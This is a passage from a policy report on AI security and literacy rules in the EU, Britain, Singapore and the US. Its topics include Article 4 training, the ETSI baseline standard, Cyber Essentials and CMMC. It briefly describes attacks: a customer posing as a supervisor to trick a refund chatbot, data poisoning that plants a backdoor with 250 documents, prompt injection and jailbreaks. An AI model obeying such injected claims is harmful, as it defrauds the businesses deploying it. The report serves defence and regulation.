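An example is a firm of 40 people that sells heating parts online and buys a customer-service chatbot from a software company. The chatbot answers questions, looks up orders and can refund up to €50. Eight support staff take over the conversations it can't handle, and an operations manager decides what it can access. The firm is a deployer, and Article 4 applies even on Cabral's narrow reading, because the Act requires that customers know they are talking to a machine.

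Under the original duty, the firm might have given everyone a short explanation of what the chatbot does and what it gets wrong. The support staff would have learned to check its advice on which parts fit which boiler, and the manager would have learned about its permissions. The firm would have recorded who learned what and when. If an authority had later asked about the training, the firm would have had to argue that its staff's AI literacy was sufficient without knowing what level the authority expected. Today it can present the same record and only has to show that the measures suited its staff and its chatbot.

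| | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the measures must aim at | A sufficient level of literacy, to the firm's best extent | Support for the development of literacy |
| Who is covered | Staff and others who operate the chatbot for the firm | The same people |
| An employee who attends and learns little | Possible evidence that the level was too low | Not a breach in itself |
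| Proof | An internal record, with no test or certificate | No set form, so an internal record should still be enough |
| Official help | Voluntary guidance and examples | The Commission must publish practical examples |

The training need not be expensive. If an hour of work costs the firm €35, a one-hour session for all 40 people costs €1,400. A lawyer's opinion on whether that session was sufficient could easily cost more, and the new wording should reduce that expense.

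Under both versions, the firm could hold a session that doesn't cover attackers. Suppose a customer tells the chatbot that he is a supervisor testing the refund function, and it refunds an order he has already received. Support staff who know this trick might notice a run of odd refunds and report it. A manager who knows it can require a person to approve every refund, which protects the firm even when the support staff are busy. The firm would do well to focus most of its training on the manager, and Article 4 allows this because the training can differ by role. Data protection law may also require the firm to train staff, as Cabral points out, because the chatbot handles customers' names and addresses.

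### Enforcement

National market surveillance authorities, not the Commission's AI Office, enforce Article 4. Their supervision was due to begin in early August 2026, so no authority was due to supervise companies during the eighteen months in which they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities and passing laws on penalties. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has republished the Commission's questions and answers, so companies there can expect it to start from the same lenient guidance.

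The possible penalties vary by country. Cabral noted that the AI Act's list of fines leaves out Article 4, although member states can add penalties in national law. The European Commission confirmed that authorities could impose these penalties, and said they might be more likely to do so after an incident caused by a lack of training. Authorities have had only four months to open cases, hear companies and reach decisions, so the number of penalties so far would be a poor guide to how strictly they will enforce the duty.

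Someone who suffers harm can also sue under national law, but the Act gives no right to compensation. Cabral expected claimants to struggle to prove that a lack of training caused their loss. A customer whose address leaked from the heating firm would have to show that training its staff would have prevented the leak. That would be difficult, since training had only a small effect in the San Diego phishing trial.

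### Whether the duty has had any effect

Velasco and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme achieving what Article 4 calls for. They give three likely reasons. Companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, while the law focuses on how AI fails and causes harm. Anyone can sell a course, and sellers have little reason to check whether buyers learn from it. Researchers developed the existing tests of AI literacy for students and the general public, and few of these tests have undergone more than basic validity checks. For the same reasons, Velasco and colleagues oppose introducing an AI literacy certificate now, which they say would make untested courses look rigorous.

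The lack of evidence also weakens the Commission's original case for abolishing the duty. Its staff paper refers to a "finding" that the duty did not achieve its objective, but the consultations it describes asked organisations about costs, uncertainty and other difficulties of compliance. They did not measure what employees knew or how they behaved. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's 2026 survey doesn't show whether the duty worked either, because all five countries it covered are outside the EU.

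The Commission could start to fill this gap with the practical examples it now has to publish. Before recommending a one-hour course to small firms, it could ask some of the companies already working with it to compare the course with a one-page rule in a randomised trial. If the rule worked as well as the course, small firms could comply at almost no cost.

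## The British code of practice that became a European standard

In 2024, DSIT considered an awareness campaign on AI security but decided that a code of practice would achieve more. It reasoned that users would have much less to do if the companies that make and run AI systems met common security requirements. DSIT drafted a voluntary code for these companies, and the code became a European standard nineteen months later.

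DSIT had surveyed 350 businesses that were using AI or thinking about it. Nearly half (47%) had no security practices specific to AI. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build in any particular security features, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. A code at least gives such customers security requirements they can ask suppliers to meet.

### From national code to European standard

The draft drew on guidelines for secure AI development that the NCSC and CISA had published in November 2023 and agencies from 18 countries had endorsed. DSIT asked for comments on the draft's 12 principles between May and August 2024. It published the final code on 31 January 2025, adding a thirteenth principle on retiring AI systems. It said in a press notice that it would submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), as it had planned from the start (DSIT, 2025).

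ETSI published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. National standards bodies then had three months to consider it, and on 8 December ETSI adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies have to publish a European standard as their own and withdraw any that conflict with it, and the deadline for doing both was 30 September 2026. Slovenia published the ETSI text in January.

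A government that wants to influence AI companies has good reason to turn its code into an international standard. Most of the leading companies are outside Britain, and a code that only British customers know about gives them little reason to change how they work. With a shared standard, a supplier can do the work once and show the result to customers in many countries. DSIT also wanted international agreement on basic requirements before anyone built a certification scheme on them. Britain had taken a similar route with smart home devices, where a voluntary code from 2018 led to compulsory security requirements.

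DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast, but this meant giving up some control. DSIT promised to update its own code to mirror ETSI's version, and in January 2026 WiredGov still described that update as coming soon. Until the update is published, British companies have two official texts to choose between, though both have the same origin and cover the same topics.

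### Phases, principles and roles

The standard divides the life of an AI system into five phases and assigns each principle to one of them.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
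| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Most of the duties fall on three kinds of organisation. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators put it to use in their own infrastructure or do this for a customer. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. If a software company trains a fraud detection model and a bank runs it, the company is the developer and the bank is the system operator. The bank is also a data custodian, because it decides which transactions the model can see. (The draft called this role "data controller", but respondents pointed out that the term already had a meaning in data protection law.)

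### What "shall" and "should" mean in practice

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), an organisation has to meet every "shall" to claim that it follows the code. It can make that claim without meeting every "should", so a buyer needs to know which provisions are only recommendations.

Organisations "shall" include AI content in their security training, fitted to each person's role, but only "should" use independent testers with the right skills for security testing. This ranking is odd, given how little training achieved in the phishing trials. Cost probably explains part of it, since adding a few slides to an existing course is much cheaper than hiring specialist testers for a week. The draft had also recommended red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. DSIT cut back the testing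 clauses after some respondents found them too prescriptive and noted that no internationally agreed framework for red teaming existed.

Some other duties became weaker between the draft and the standard:

- The draft required developers to validate that training data from public sources would not compromise their security. The standard only requires them to document where they got it and how they used it.
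- The draft required system operators to be able to restore a system to a known good state after an attack. This is now a recommendation, although they still have to create and test a recovery plan.
- The draft required safeguards around a model's outputs that did not themselves rely on AI. The standard recommends designing systems so that people can oversee them.

The first change is easy to defend. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and no developer can promise to find 250 documents among hundreds of millions. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoning after training, if at all. If they record each page's address and the date they collected it, they can at least check later whether a page reported as poisoned was in their data.

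The third change is a greater loss, because safeguards outside the model are the main defence against prompt injection. One strong requirement remains. Developers and operators must still give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and must assess the risk of those permissions. For example, an assistant that can read a calendar but cannot send email cannot email the calendar to an attacker, even if it reads instructions to do so.

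The standard is less strict about components. An operator may use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if it records the reason, for example that no other supplier offered an alternative. The operator must also assess the risk, put controls in place and share the documentation with users in an accessible form. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the example of a company that picks a fraud detection model from a public platform because it raises fewer false alarms than its rivals, although the model has no documentation and its developer can't supply any. To compensate, the company scans the model, tests it with simulated attacks, tries it on low-risk cases first and monitors it closely.

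This is realistic, because a flat ban would rule out many useful models. It also lets a commercial advantage justify using a model of unknown origin, so the protection depends almost entirely on how good the controls are.

### A hospital chatbot

One example in ETSI's guide is a hospital chatbot that uses a model through another company's service. Suppose instead that a hospital downloads an open-weight model from a public platform and fine-tunes it on 20,000 old messages between patients and the booking office. The chatbot runs on the hospital's own servers, gives general health advice and can book or cancel appointments.

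The hospital is now a developer because it adapted the model, a system operator because it runs the chatbot, and a data custodian because it controls the messages. Nearly all the requirements therefore fall on the hospital. The company that made the original model is also a developer, but it may never have heard of the standard, and the hospital has no contract that would let it require the company to comply.

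| Subject | What the hospital has to do | Evidence an assessor would want |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Assess the AI-specific risks of the downloaded model | A dated assessment that names the model's source and version, with the results of a scan for malicious code |
| Poor documentation | Justify the choice, assess the risk, add controls and inform patients | A comparison with other models, proof that the controls work and the notice to patients |
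| Evaluations | Re-run evaluations on the model it intends to use | The tests, the results and the exact version tested |
| Hashes | Release hashes for any model components it shares | A published hash that matches the file |
| Logging | Log system and user actions | The complete record of a test booking made by the assessor |
| Disclosure | Explain how it uses and stores patients' data, and the chatbot's limitations | The page that patients see, checked against where the data actually goes |
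| Disposal | Involve the data custodian and securely delete the applicable data and settings | Deletion records that also cover backups |

Due diligence is fairly easy to check. The guide suggests recording the model's source, version, licence and history, and scanning the file, because some model files can hide code that runs when someone loads them. Assessors will find it harder to judge whether the model counts as well documented, because the standard sets no threshold. If the model's makers published test results but did not list their training data, one assessor might accept this and another might ask for the written justification.

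The clause on evaluations also doesn't specify which evaluations to run or what score is good enough, so the hospital could meet the wording by repeating a general knowledge test. For chatbots, the guide suggests consulting other people's evaluations as an alternative to running new ones, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to "re-run" them. Useful tests would include messages that try to make the chatbot reveal or cancel another patient's appointment. These tests would still be unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the hospital doesn't know what triggers it.

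Hashes are the easiest item to assess. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different hash. Whoever passes on a model must release its hash, so the hospital would have to provide one if it gave its fine-tuned version to a clinic. For the model it downloaded, the hospital can calculate the hash and compare it with the one the maker published. This takes a few minutes and has a clear result, but a match only shows that the file is the one the maker released. It would not reveal poisoned training data, and it would not have helped in October's attack on LiteLLM, where the official release was malicious.

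The draft recommended that operators log all of the system's inputs and outputs. The standard makes logging compulsory but describes what to log more loosely, as "system and user actions". A hospital might therefore record that the chatbot cancelled an appointment without keeping the message that made it do so. If that message was a prompt injection, an investigator would need to see it. But a complete archive of patients' questions about their health would attract thieves, so the hospital has to decide how much to keep and for how long. The standard sets no retention period. It also recommends analysing the logs but doesn't require it, so the hospital could comply even if nobody looked at them until something went wrong.

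Besides providing a privacy notice, operators have to tell users about security threats that developers could not resolve, such as prompt injection. They also have to announce model updates in advance. The guide suggests at least a month's notice, but one of its examples has a company fixing critical vulnerabilities in outside components within 48 hours. If the fix is a new version of the model, an operator can't meet both periods. Neither is compulsory, and a sensible assessor would accept the faster fix.

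The clauses on disposal need better drafting. When the hospital retires the chatbot, it has to delete "applicable data and configuration details", which doesn't clearly include the fine-tuned weights. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so the hospital should also delete the weights, which may contain fragments of patients' messages. Another clause requires an organisation that transfers or shares ownership of a model to "securely dispose of these assets". Read literally, this clause would stop the hospital from using its chatbot after sharing ownership of it with a clinic. ETSI presumably meant only copies that an organisation no longer needs.

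### Requirements that are too vague to test

An assessor could reasonably judge most of the items in the table, but would have much less basis for judging several other requirements.

Developers and operators have to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The standard doesn't specify which attacks or how skilled an attacker to assume. No chatbot could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection. An assessor who tries ten well-known attacks and finds that the chatbot resists them all has learned something useful, but another assessor using ten different attacks might fail the same chatbot.

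Developers must also give confidential weights "proportionate" protection, and operators must choose controls that fit their own tolerance for risk, taking cost into account. A hospital that tolerates a lot of risk could do very little and still argue that it complied. An assessor can check that the hospital followed a process but has no external standard for judging whether the result is secure.

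Some vagueness is unavoidable in a document that covers both a small charity with a chatbot and a company training one of the world's largest models. A list of specific attacks would also go out of date quickly. DSIT said it kept detail out of the code because it did not want to be prescriptive, and put suggestions in the guide instead. This works for an organisation that wants to improve, but less well for a buyer comparing two suppliers that both say they comply.

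### The missing test method

The guide leaves this problem unsolved because it does not cover how to verify conformity. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, which is supposed to explain how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard. The reference gives no version or date, and it is unclear whether ETSI has finished the document. *ETSI EN 304 223*, on the software architecture site arc42, lists another companion document, TR 104 159, as forthcoming. It would apply the standard to generative AI, which includes chatbots.

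ETSI has previously paired baseline requirements with a separate test method for smart home devices. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said the method made test results comparable. But those requirements deal with elementary weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, that a laboratory can check for quickly. Resistance to prompt injection is a matter of degree, so a test method for AI would have to specify the attacks, the number of attempts and an acceptable failure rate, then revise them as attackers improve.

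Without a common method, organisations can still assess themselves or pay a security company to assess them. This may be enough for the hospital, which mainly wants to find its own mistakes. A supplier's statement that it complies is less useful to a customer, who would need to see what the assessor tested.

### Objections and the government's replies

DSIT's consultation drew 123 responses. Of those who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard and 11% opposed it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures are weak evidence of opinion across the industry, because respondents chose to take part and a trade body with hundreds of members counted as one response. One such body, techUK (2024), reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

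Other critics wanted DSIT to make the requirements compulsory at once. DSIT replied that its approach had clear support and that it wanted international agreement first. In its original proposal, it had also said that it needed to understand the evidence better before regulating. This was a fair reason for caution in 2024, when all but a few of the 22 attacks on AI in its risk assessment were demonstrations rather than real incidents. That reason is weaker now that attackers have twice used LiteLLM to steal credentials.

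The most common complaint was a lack of detail. Only 45% thought the draft gave organisations enough detail to improve security, while 32% thought it did not and the rest didn't know. DSIT called this a majority, which is true only if the don't-knows are excluded. It still responded to the complaint by commissioning the implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, and ETSI developed its own guide from his.

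Cost was another concern. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about it, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, but very few supplied figures. DSIT replied that the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. This comparison leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the code would reduce that likelihood. If compliance costs the hospital £20,000 a year and a serious attack would cost it £500,000, the code pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least four percentage points. A reduction that large is possible for a chatbot connected to patients' appointments, but unlikely for one that only gives out visiting hours. This calculation covers only the hospital's own costs and excludes harm to patients.

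Some respondents doubted that enough people had the skills to do the work. DSIT commissioned a study of the British market and reported that a significant number of companies offered services matching parts of the code. This shows that a hospital could find someone to hire, but not whether it could afford them or recognise a competent tester.

### Uptake and legal force

DSIT said in 2024 that it planned to monitor how widely organisations adopted the code and whether it was effective, and to work with organisations across sectors to encourage adoption. Slovenia can publish the standard without any Slovenian company following it, so publication by national standards bodies is not evidence of uptake or effectiveness. Repeating the survey of 350 businesses would be more informative. In 2024, only about 28% said they expected particular security features from AI companies, and that share should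 have risen if the code is working.

Counting organisations that say they comply would be less useful while each can interpret the vaguer requirements for itself. Comparing incidents at organisations that follow the code with incidents at similar ones that don't would be better, although careful organisations would probably adopt the code first.

The standard has no legal force of its own, and no country appears to have made it compulsory. The September deadline applied to standards bodies, not companies. Complying with the standard does not automatically bring a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, even though it is a European standard. Britain could still turn some of the requirements into law, as it did for smart home devices, and DSIT has said it will continue to consider regulation.

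For now, the standard is most likely to become binding through contracts. It requires organisations to carry out due diligence on outside providers and recommends making sure that those providers follow it too. A hospital that buys a chatbot could require the supplier to meet every "shall" requirement in the standard, and could sue if the supplier didn't. The hospital would be wise to add some of the recommendations to the contract, starting with independent testing, and to specify which attacks the chatbot has to resist.

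## Certifying organisations: schemes in Britain, Singapore and the United States

Organisational certification is meant to show buyers how well a company secures its own computers, which can help when they can't judge the security of its AI product. An assessor checks how the company controls access, installs updates and protects its network but, unlike a product certifier, does not examine the chatbot or model it sells. These checks still matter for AI because an intruder in a poorly protected network can copy model weights or alter software before it reaches customers.

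### Cyber Essentials in Britain

The British government launched its scheme, Cyber Essentials, in 2014. Government specialists designed it to stop attackers who come in over the internet using publicly known tools. Outside experts suggested many more controls, but the designers kept to five, partly because each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive for companies, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. The five controls are:

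- firewalls, so that outsiders can reach only the services that need to be on the internet
- secure configuration, which means setting up computers with few weaknesses and no unnecessary services
- user access control, so that only authorised people have accounts and each account opens only what its owner needs
- malware protection
- security updates, to fix known weaknesses

For the basic certificate, a company answers an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Companies have to renew every year.

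The Cyber Essentials controls are basic, but organisations with more prestigious certificates don't always have all of them. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which DSIT commissioned, included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the controls.

On 3 November 2026, the government cut the price by 75% for businesses with fewer than 250 staff. They now pay £80 to £125 plus VAT (DCMS, *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026), which implies a full price of £320 to £500. (DCMS is the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which took over DSIT's cyber security team in July.) The fee is often the smaller cost. One large business told Pye Tait Consulting that the scheme had alerted it to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their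 life. This was useful to know, but replacing them costs far more than the certificate.

Assessors awarded 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, 46,245 of them basic and 15,185 Plus, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). That is a fifth more than in the previous year. Organisations with Plus appear in both counts, so the number of certified organisations is closer to 46,000, or less than 1% of those in Britain. In 2023, 31% of large businesses had a certificate, compared with 0.2% of businesses with fewer than ten staff.

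### Why companies apply

Many companies get certified because a customer insists on it. Since 2014, central government has required the certificate for some contracts, notably those that involve personal information or certain IT services. When Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders, 35% gave government contracts as their main reason for first applying. A third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required certification.

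Large private companies are now adding to this pressure. By November more than 230 businesses had signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to requiring Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. They can refer groups of small suppliers for free certification, and some of those suppliers also get a free adviser. This is a sensible way to share the cost, since small suppliers would otherwise have to pay for assurance that the large company wants.

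Procurement also helps to correct the market for lemons, in which suppliers earn nothing for being careful. Among certificate holders, 61% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, compared with 23% of organisations that had never held a certificate. But a company that needs a certificate quickly to bid for a contract has a reason to overstate its security in the questionnaire. Plus guards against this better because an assessor tests some of the answers.

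### Do certified firms suffer fewer losses?

The evidence usually cited for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations make fewer insurance claims. In the UK government's October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited "recent insurance data" that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. She said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security. The NCSC and IASME, the company that runs the scheme, have also used the 92% figure.

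The UK government repeated the figure a year later in its *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025). The footnote cites certificate statistics and the scheme's website instead of a study, so readers can't check how many firms were compared, in which years, or whether the two groups were similar in size. Some official statements also refer to organisations with the certificate, while others refer to those with the "controls in place", which could be a much larger group. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses said they followed all five controls.

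The method behind an earlier figure for the reduction, 80%, is slightly clearer. The figure appeared in Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation, which the government published on the day of the minister's speech, and came from the NCSC's 2023 annual review. The review compared 2022 claims by certified organisations with those by uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. This rules out differences in what the insurance covers, but the firms themselves may still differ because of selection. A firm that chooses to certify probably has someone who looks after its computers, and would have had fewer claims than other firms even without the scheme.

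**An illustration with invented numbers.** Suppose that 10% of uncertified firms claim in a year, and 0.8% of certified firms do. The gap is 92%. But suppose the certified firms were careful to begin with, and only 2% of them would have claimed without the scheme. The scheme has then reduced their claims from 2% to 0.8%, which is a reduction of 60%. For every 1,000 certified firms it prevents 12 claims a year, while someone who took the 92% at face value would credit it with 92. Other assumptions give very different answers, although the gap between certified and uncertified firms is 92% in every row of this table:

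| Certified firms that would have claimed without the scheme | Claims prevented per 1,000 firms | Reduction due to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 92% |
| 5% | 42 | 84% |
| 2% | 12 | 60% |
| 1% | 2 | 20% |
| 0.8% | 0 | 0% |

Some evidence suggests that selection is large in practice. Pye Tait Consulting asked certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control if they had never certified, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. The evaluation acknowledges that some respondents probably overstated what they would have done. It also surveyed 516 organisations that had never certified, but could not match them in detail with the certified ones. It did not try to measure the scheme's effect on the number of successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and companies are reluctant to report them.

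Other evidence at least partly avoids the selection problem. In 2015 Such and colleagues examined 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit from the internet and judged that the five controls would deal with 99% of them. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, they found that the controls dealt fully with 69% of weaknesses and partly with another 29%. These studies are good evidence that the controls work when a company applies them properly, but they don't show how many companies apply them because of the certificate.

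The wealth manager St James's Place made Plus compulsory across its network of partner firms and reported about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. This is a better comparison than the insurance figure in one respect, because every partner had to take part and careful firms could not select themselves into the certified group. However, other security changes made around the same time could explain some of the fall, and IASME has an interest in publicising good results. Among companies that use the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and the rest found it too hard to judge.

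The scheme probably prevents some attacks, though fewer than the 92% figure implies, and it is cheap enough that it may still be worthwhile. In the illustration, where it prevents 12 claims per 1,000 firms, a £500 certificate pays for itself if the average prevented attack would have cost at least £42,000. At the discounted price of £125, the threshold is about £10,000. These sums leave out staff time and new equipment. DCMS puts the average cost of a significant attack at £195,000, far above both thresholds, but that estimate rests mainly on American data and covers firms of all sizes, and a very small firm would usually lose much less.

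The government could learn more from the free certificates. If more small suppliers apply than there are places, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners' and losers' insurance claims over a few years.

### Attacks on AI that the five controls miss

Some attacks on AI systems start with the kind of mistake that Cyber Essentials is designed to prevent. For example, Shriki found some LiteLLM servers with the default master key, which a company that took secure configuration seriously would have changed. Access control makes it harder for someone with a stolen password to copy a model's weights. It can also limit the damage from prompt injection if a company gives its AI assistant an account with few permissions.

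The controls don't stop the injection itself or detect poisoned training data, because neither involves malware or a weakness that an update would fix. A company could pass Cyber Essentials Plus even if its chatbot showed customers each other's orders.

Malicious software components are harder to guard against. Malware protection may catch a known malicious package, but LiteLLM's October release was new and carried the company's genuine signature. Updating quickly can make matters worse, as it did in March when LiteLLM automatically installed the corrupted version of Trivy. A company can avoid most of this risk by installing security fixes promptly and keeping everything else at a fixed version, but that takes more judgement than following a rule to update within two weeks.

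Pye Tait Consulting points out that the scheme was also never meant to stop skilled attackers who pick a particular target. Such attackers want the weights of leading models. Cyber Essentials is a reasonable minimum for a company that trains one, but the certificate doesn't assure the company's customers that the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service.

### Singapore's additions for AI

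In April 2025 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) extended its two certification marks to cover AI, cloud services and the computers that control physical equipment. Cyber Essentials, which is separate from the British scheme of the same name, is aimed at small firms, and Cyber Trust is more demanding. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How*, the minister who launched the change said that new technologies gave attackers more ways in and that breaches were becoming more common, especially at small and medium-sized firms.

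The Cyber Essentials mark gained guidance on protecting a firm against the most common AI-related attacks, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Adopting Robust Cybersecurity Practices*. The Cyber Trust mark added AI as a new area in the template that companies and assessors work through. Companies could already draw on CSA's October 2024 guide, which set out practical measures for owners of AI systems.

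An AI assessment is more useful when its questions are specific. An assessor of the heating-parts firm whose chatbot can refund up to €50 could ask which customer records the chatbot can open, who can raise the refund limit and how the firm would notice a run of strange refunds. Asking whether the firm has a policy on AI would reveal much less. Better still, the assessor could pose as a supervisor and ask the chatbot for money.

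The subsidies give a rough idea of how large the AI part is. CSA pays part of a small firm's first certification fee until February 2028. For a firm with up to ten devices, CSA's *Certification for the Cyber Trust mark* lists subsidies of up to 1,375 Singapore dollars for the ordinary part of Cyber Trust and up to 225 for AI. The equivalent amounts for Cyber Essentials are 250 and 50, according to *Cyber Essentials Mark* by the certification company SGS. If subsidies reflect the work involved, assessors spend five or six times as long on the ordinary part as on AI. That may be right for an office that uses one chatbot, but it seems to leave too little time for AI when a company's main product is an AI system.

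CSA also pays up to 70% of the cost of consultants who help small firms implement the Cyber Essentials measures. For many firms this will be worth more than the subsidy for the certificate, because the measures are what protect them. CSA has considered requiring organisations that handle sensitive data to hold a mark to get a licence or bid for government contracts. If it does, Singapore will rely on the same procurement pressure that drives the British scheme. The marks may also be useful abroad. Kong and Goh report in *Singapore’s Cyber Trust mark expansion and growing international adoption* that organisations elsewhere in Southeast Asia have begun referring to Cyber Trust, and that CSA has mapped it to ISO 27001. A company with one certificate can therefore reuse some of its work for the other.

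### The American defence scheme

Companies that sell to the US military face much stricter requirements. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, created the tiered Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019. Its rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information come from NIST 800-171, the American standards agency's list of 110 security requirements. In the first phase, most contractors assess themselves. The second phase, planned for 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor.

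The department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026. The US Small Business Administration had estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that there were also too few assessors. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cited government research suggesting that the rule would drive many businesses out of defence work. Losing them would also be a security problem, because the military would depend more heavily on the suppliers that remained.

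Contractors still have to meet NIST 800-171, which the department enforces for now through self-assessments and checks by government staff. The department also asked for comments on the whole scheme and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents were contractors affected by the scheme, and many would have had to pay for the audits, so one might have expected a larger majority.

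Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon technology chief who led the scheme's early development, opposes loosening it. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) wants the Pentagon to keep making the case for outside assessors, which is that companies are poor judges of their own security. Some British evidence supports this. The lighting manufacturer Marl International told Pye Tait Consulting that its outside assessment for Plus had turned up problems it could then fix. Organisations that had never certified were also about as confident in their security as those that had, although most of the uncertified ones followed no outside scheme.

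The argument against expensive audits is that they describe a company only on the day of the visit. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a more dynamic scheme that relies less on such snapshots. LiteLLM illustrates her concern, since it relaxed its rule for approving releases in the week of the October attack. But a self-assessment is also a snapshot, and a less reliable one. Continuous monitoring would fix this for things a computer can measure, such as missing updates, but someone would still have to check that it covers the right machines. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's reform task force set out short- and medium-term steps in late October.

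### A security framework for military AI

Seven months before the suspension, Congress ordered the Pentagon to build its AI security rules on top of CMMC. The order is in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The Pentagon must write a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, then make the framework binding through its procurement rules.

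The framework goes well beyond Cyber Essentials or NIST 800-171 because it must address attacks specific to AI. The law lists data poisoning, tampering, theft of systems or data, counterfeit parts and insider threats, and it includes model weights and training data among the things to protect. It also requires continuous monitoring and training in AI security.

Congress wanted stricter requirements where the risk is greater. The Pentagon has to give priority to the most capable AI systems, because skilled attackers want these most. The strictest tier should protect them about as well as the government protects its own national security systems. Requirements for other contractors have to fit the work they do. For example, a company that only hosts a model should not have to follow rules about collecting training data.

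The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the harm from slowing down AI development. This is reasonable, but the two are hard to compare. A contractor can show that a new rule delayed its model by three months, but there is no way to prove that the rule prevented a theft. In a dispute, the harm is therefore likely to seem more certain than the benefits.

Progress is hard to judge from outside because the law sets no deadline for the framework and required only a status update to Congress within 180 days. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the due date for that update at 16 June 2026. Less than four weeks after that date, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, the scheme that the framework is supposed to extend. The requirement to build on CMMC applies only "to the maximum extent feasible", so the Pentagon could write separate AI rules if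 the reform takes too long.

A companion provision, section 1512, covers the security of the AI that the department itself uses. It required a department-wide policy within 180 days and a report to Congress on current practices and gaps by 31 August 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the policy has to address poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

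A small contractor could face a bill of nearly $600,000 for ordinary security under CMMC, and adding the AI framework's poisoning tests and round-the-clock monitoring would drive more small contractors away. The Pentagon could avoid this by using the risk-based approach in section 1513. A firm whose model predicts when trucks need new tyres could assess itself against a short list of requirements, and the department could send its limited number of assessors to the few companies that hold model weights worth stealing.

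## Product certification under the EU Cybersecurity Act

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for certifying products. Specialists examine and attack the product itself instead of auditing the company that makes it. A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them. Before the Act, a manufacturer selling in several countries often had to get the same product certified more than once.

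When the European Commission proposed to reform the framework in January 2026, the EU had formally adopted only one scheme under it, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*. That scheme, EUCC, is voluntary and has applied since 27 February 2025. It builds on the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing product security, which European certifiers have used for almost 30 years. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024).

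### From claim to certificate

Suppose a company makes an encrypted USB drive and wants to sell it to hospitals. It first chooses the target of evaluation, which is what will be examined. This can be the whole drive or only a part, such as the chip that checks the PIN. It then writes a security target, a document that states the product's security claims. One claim might be that someone who finds the drive can't read the files without the PIN.

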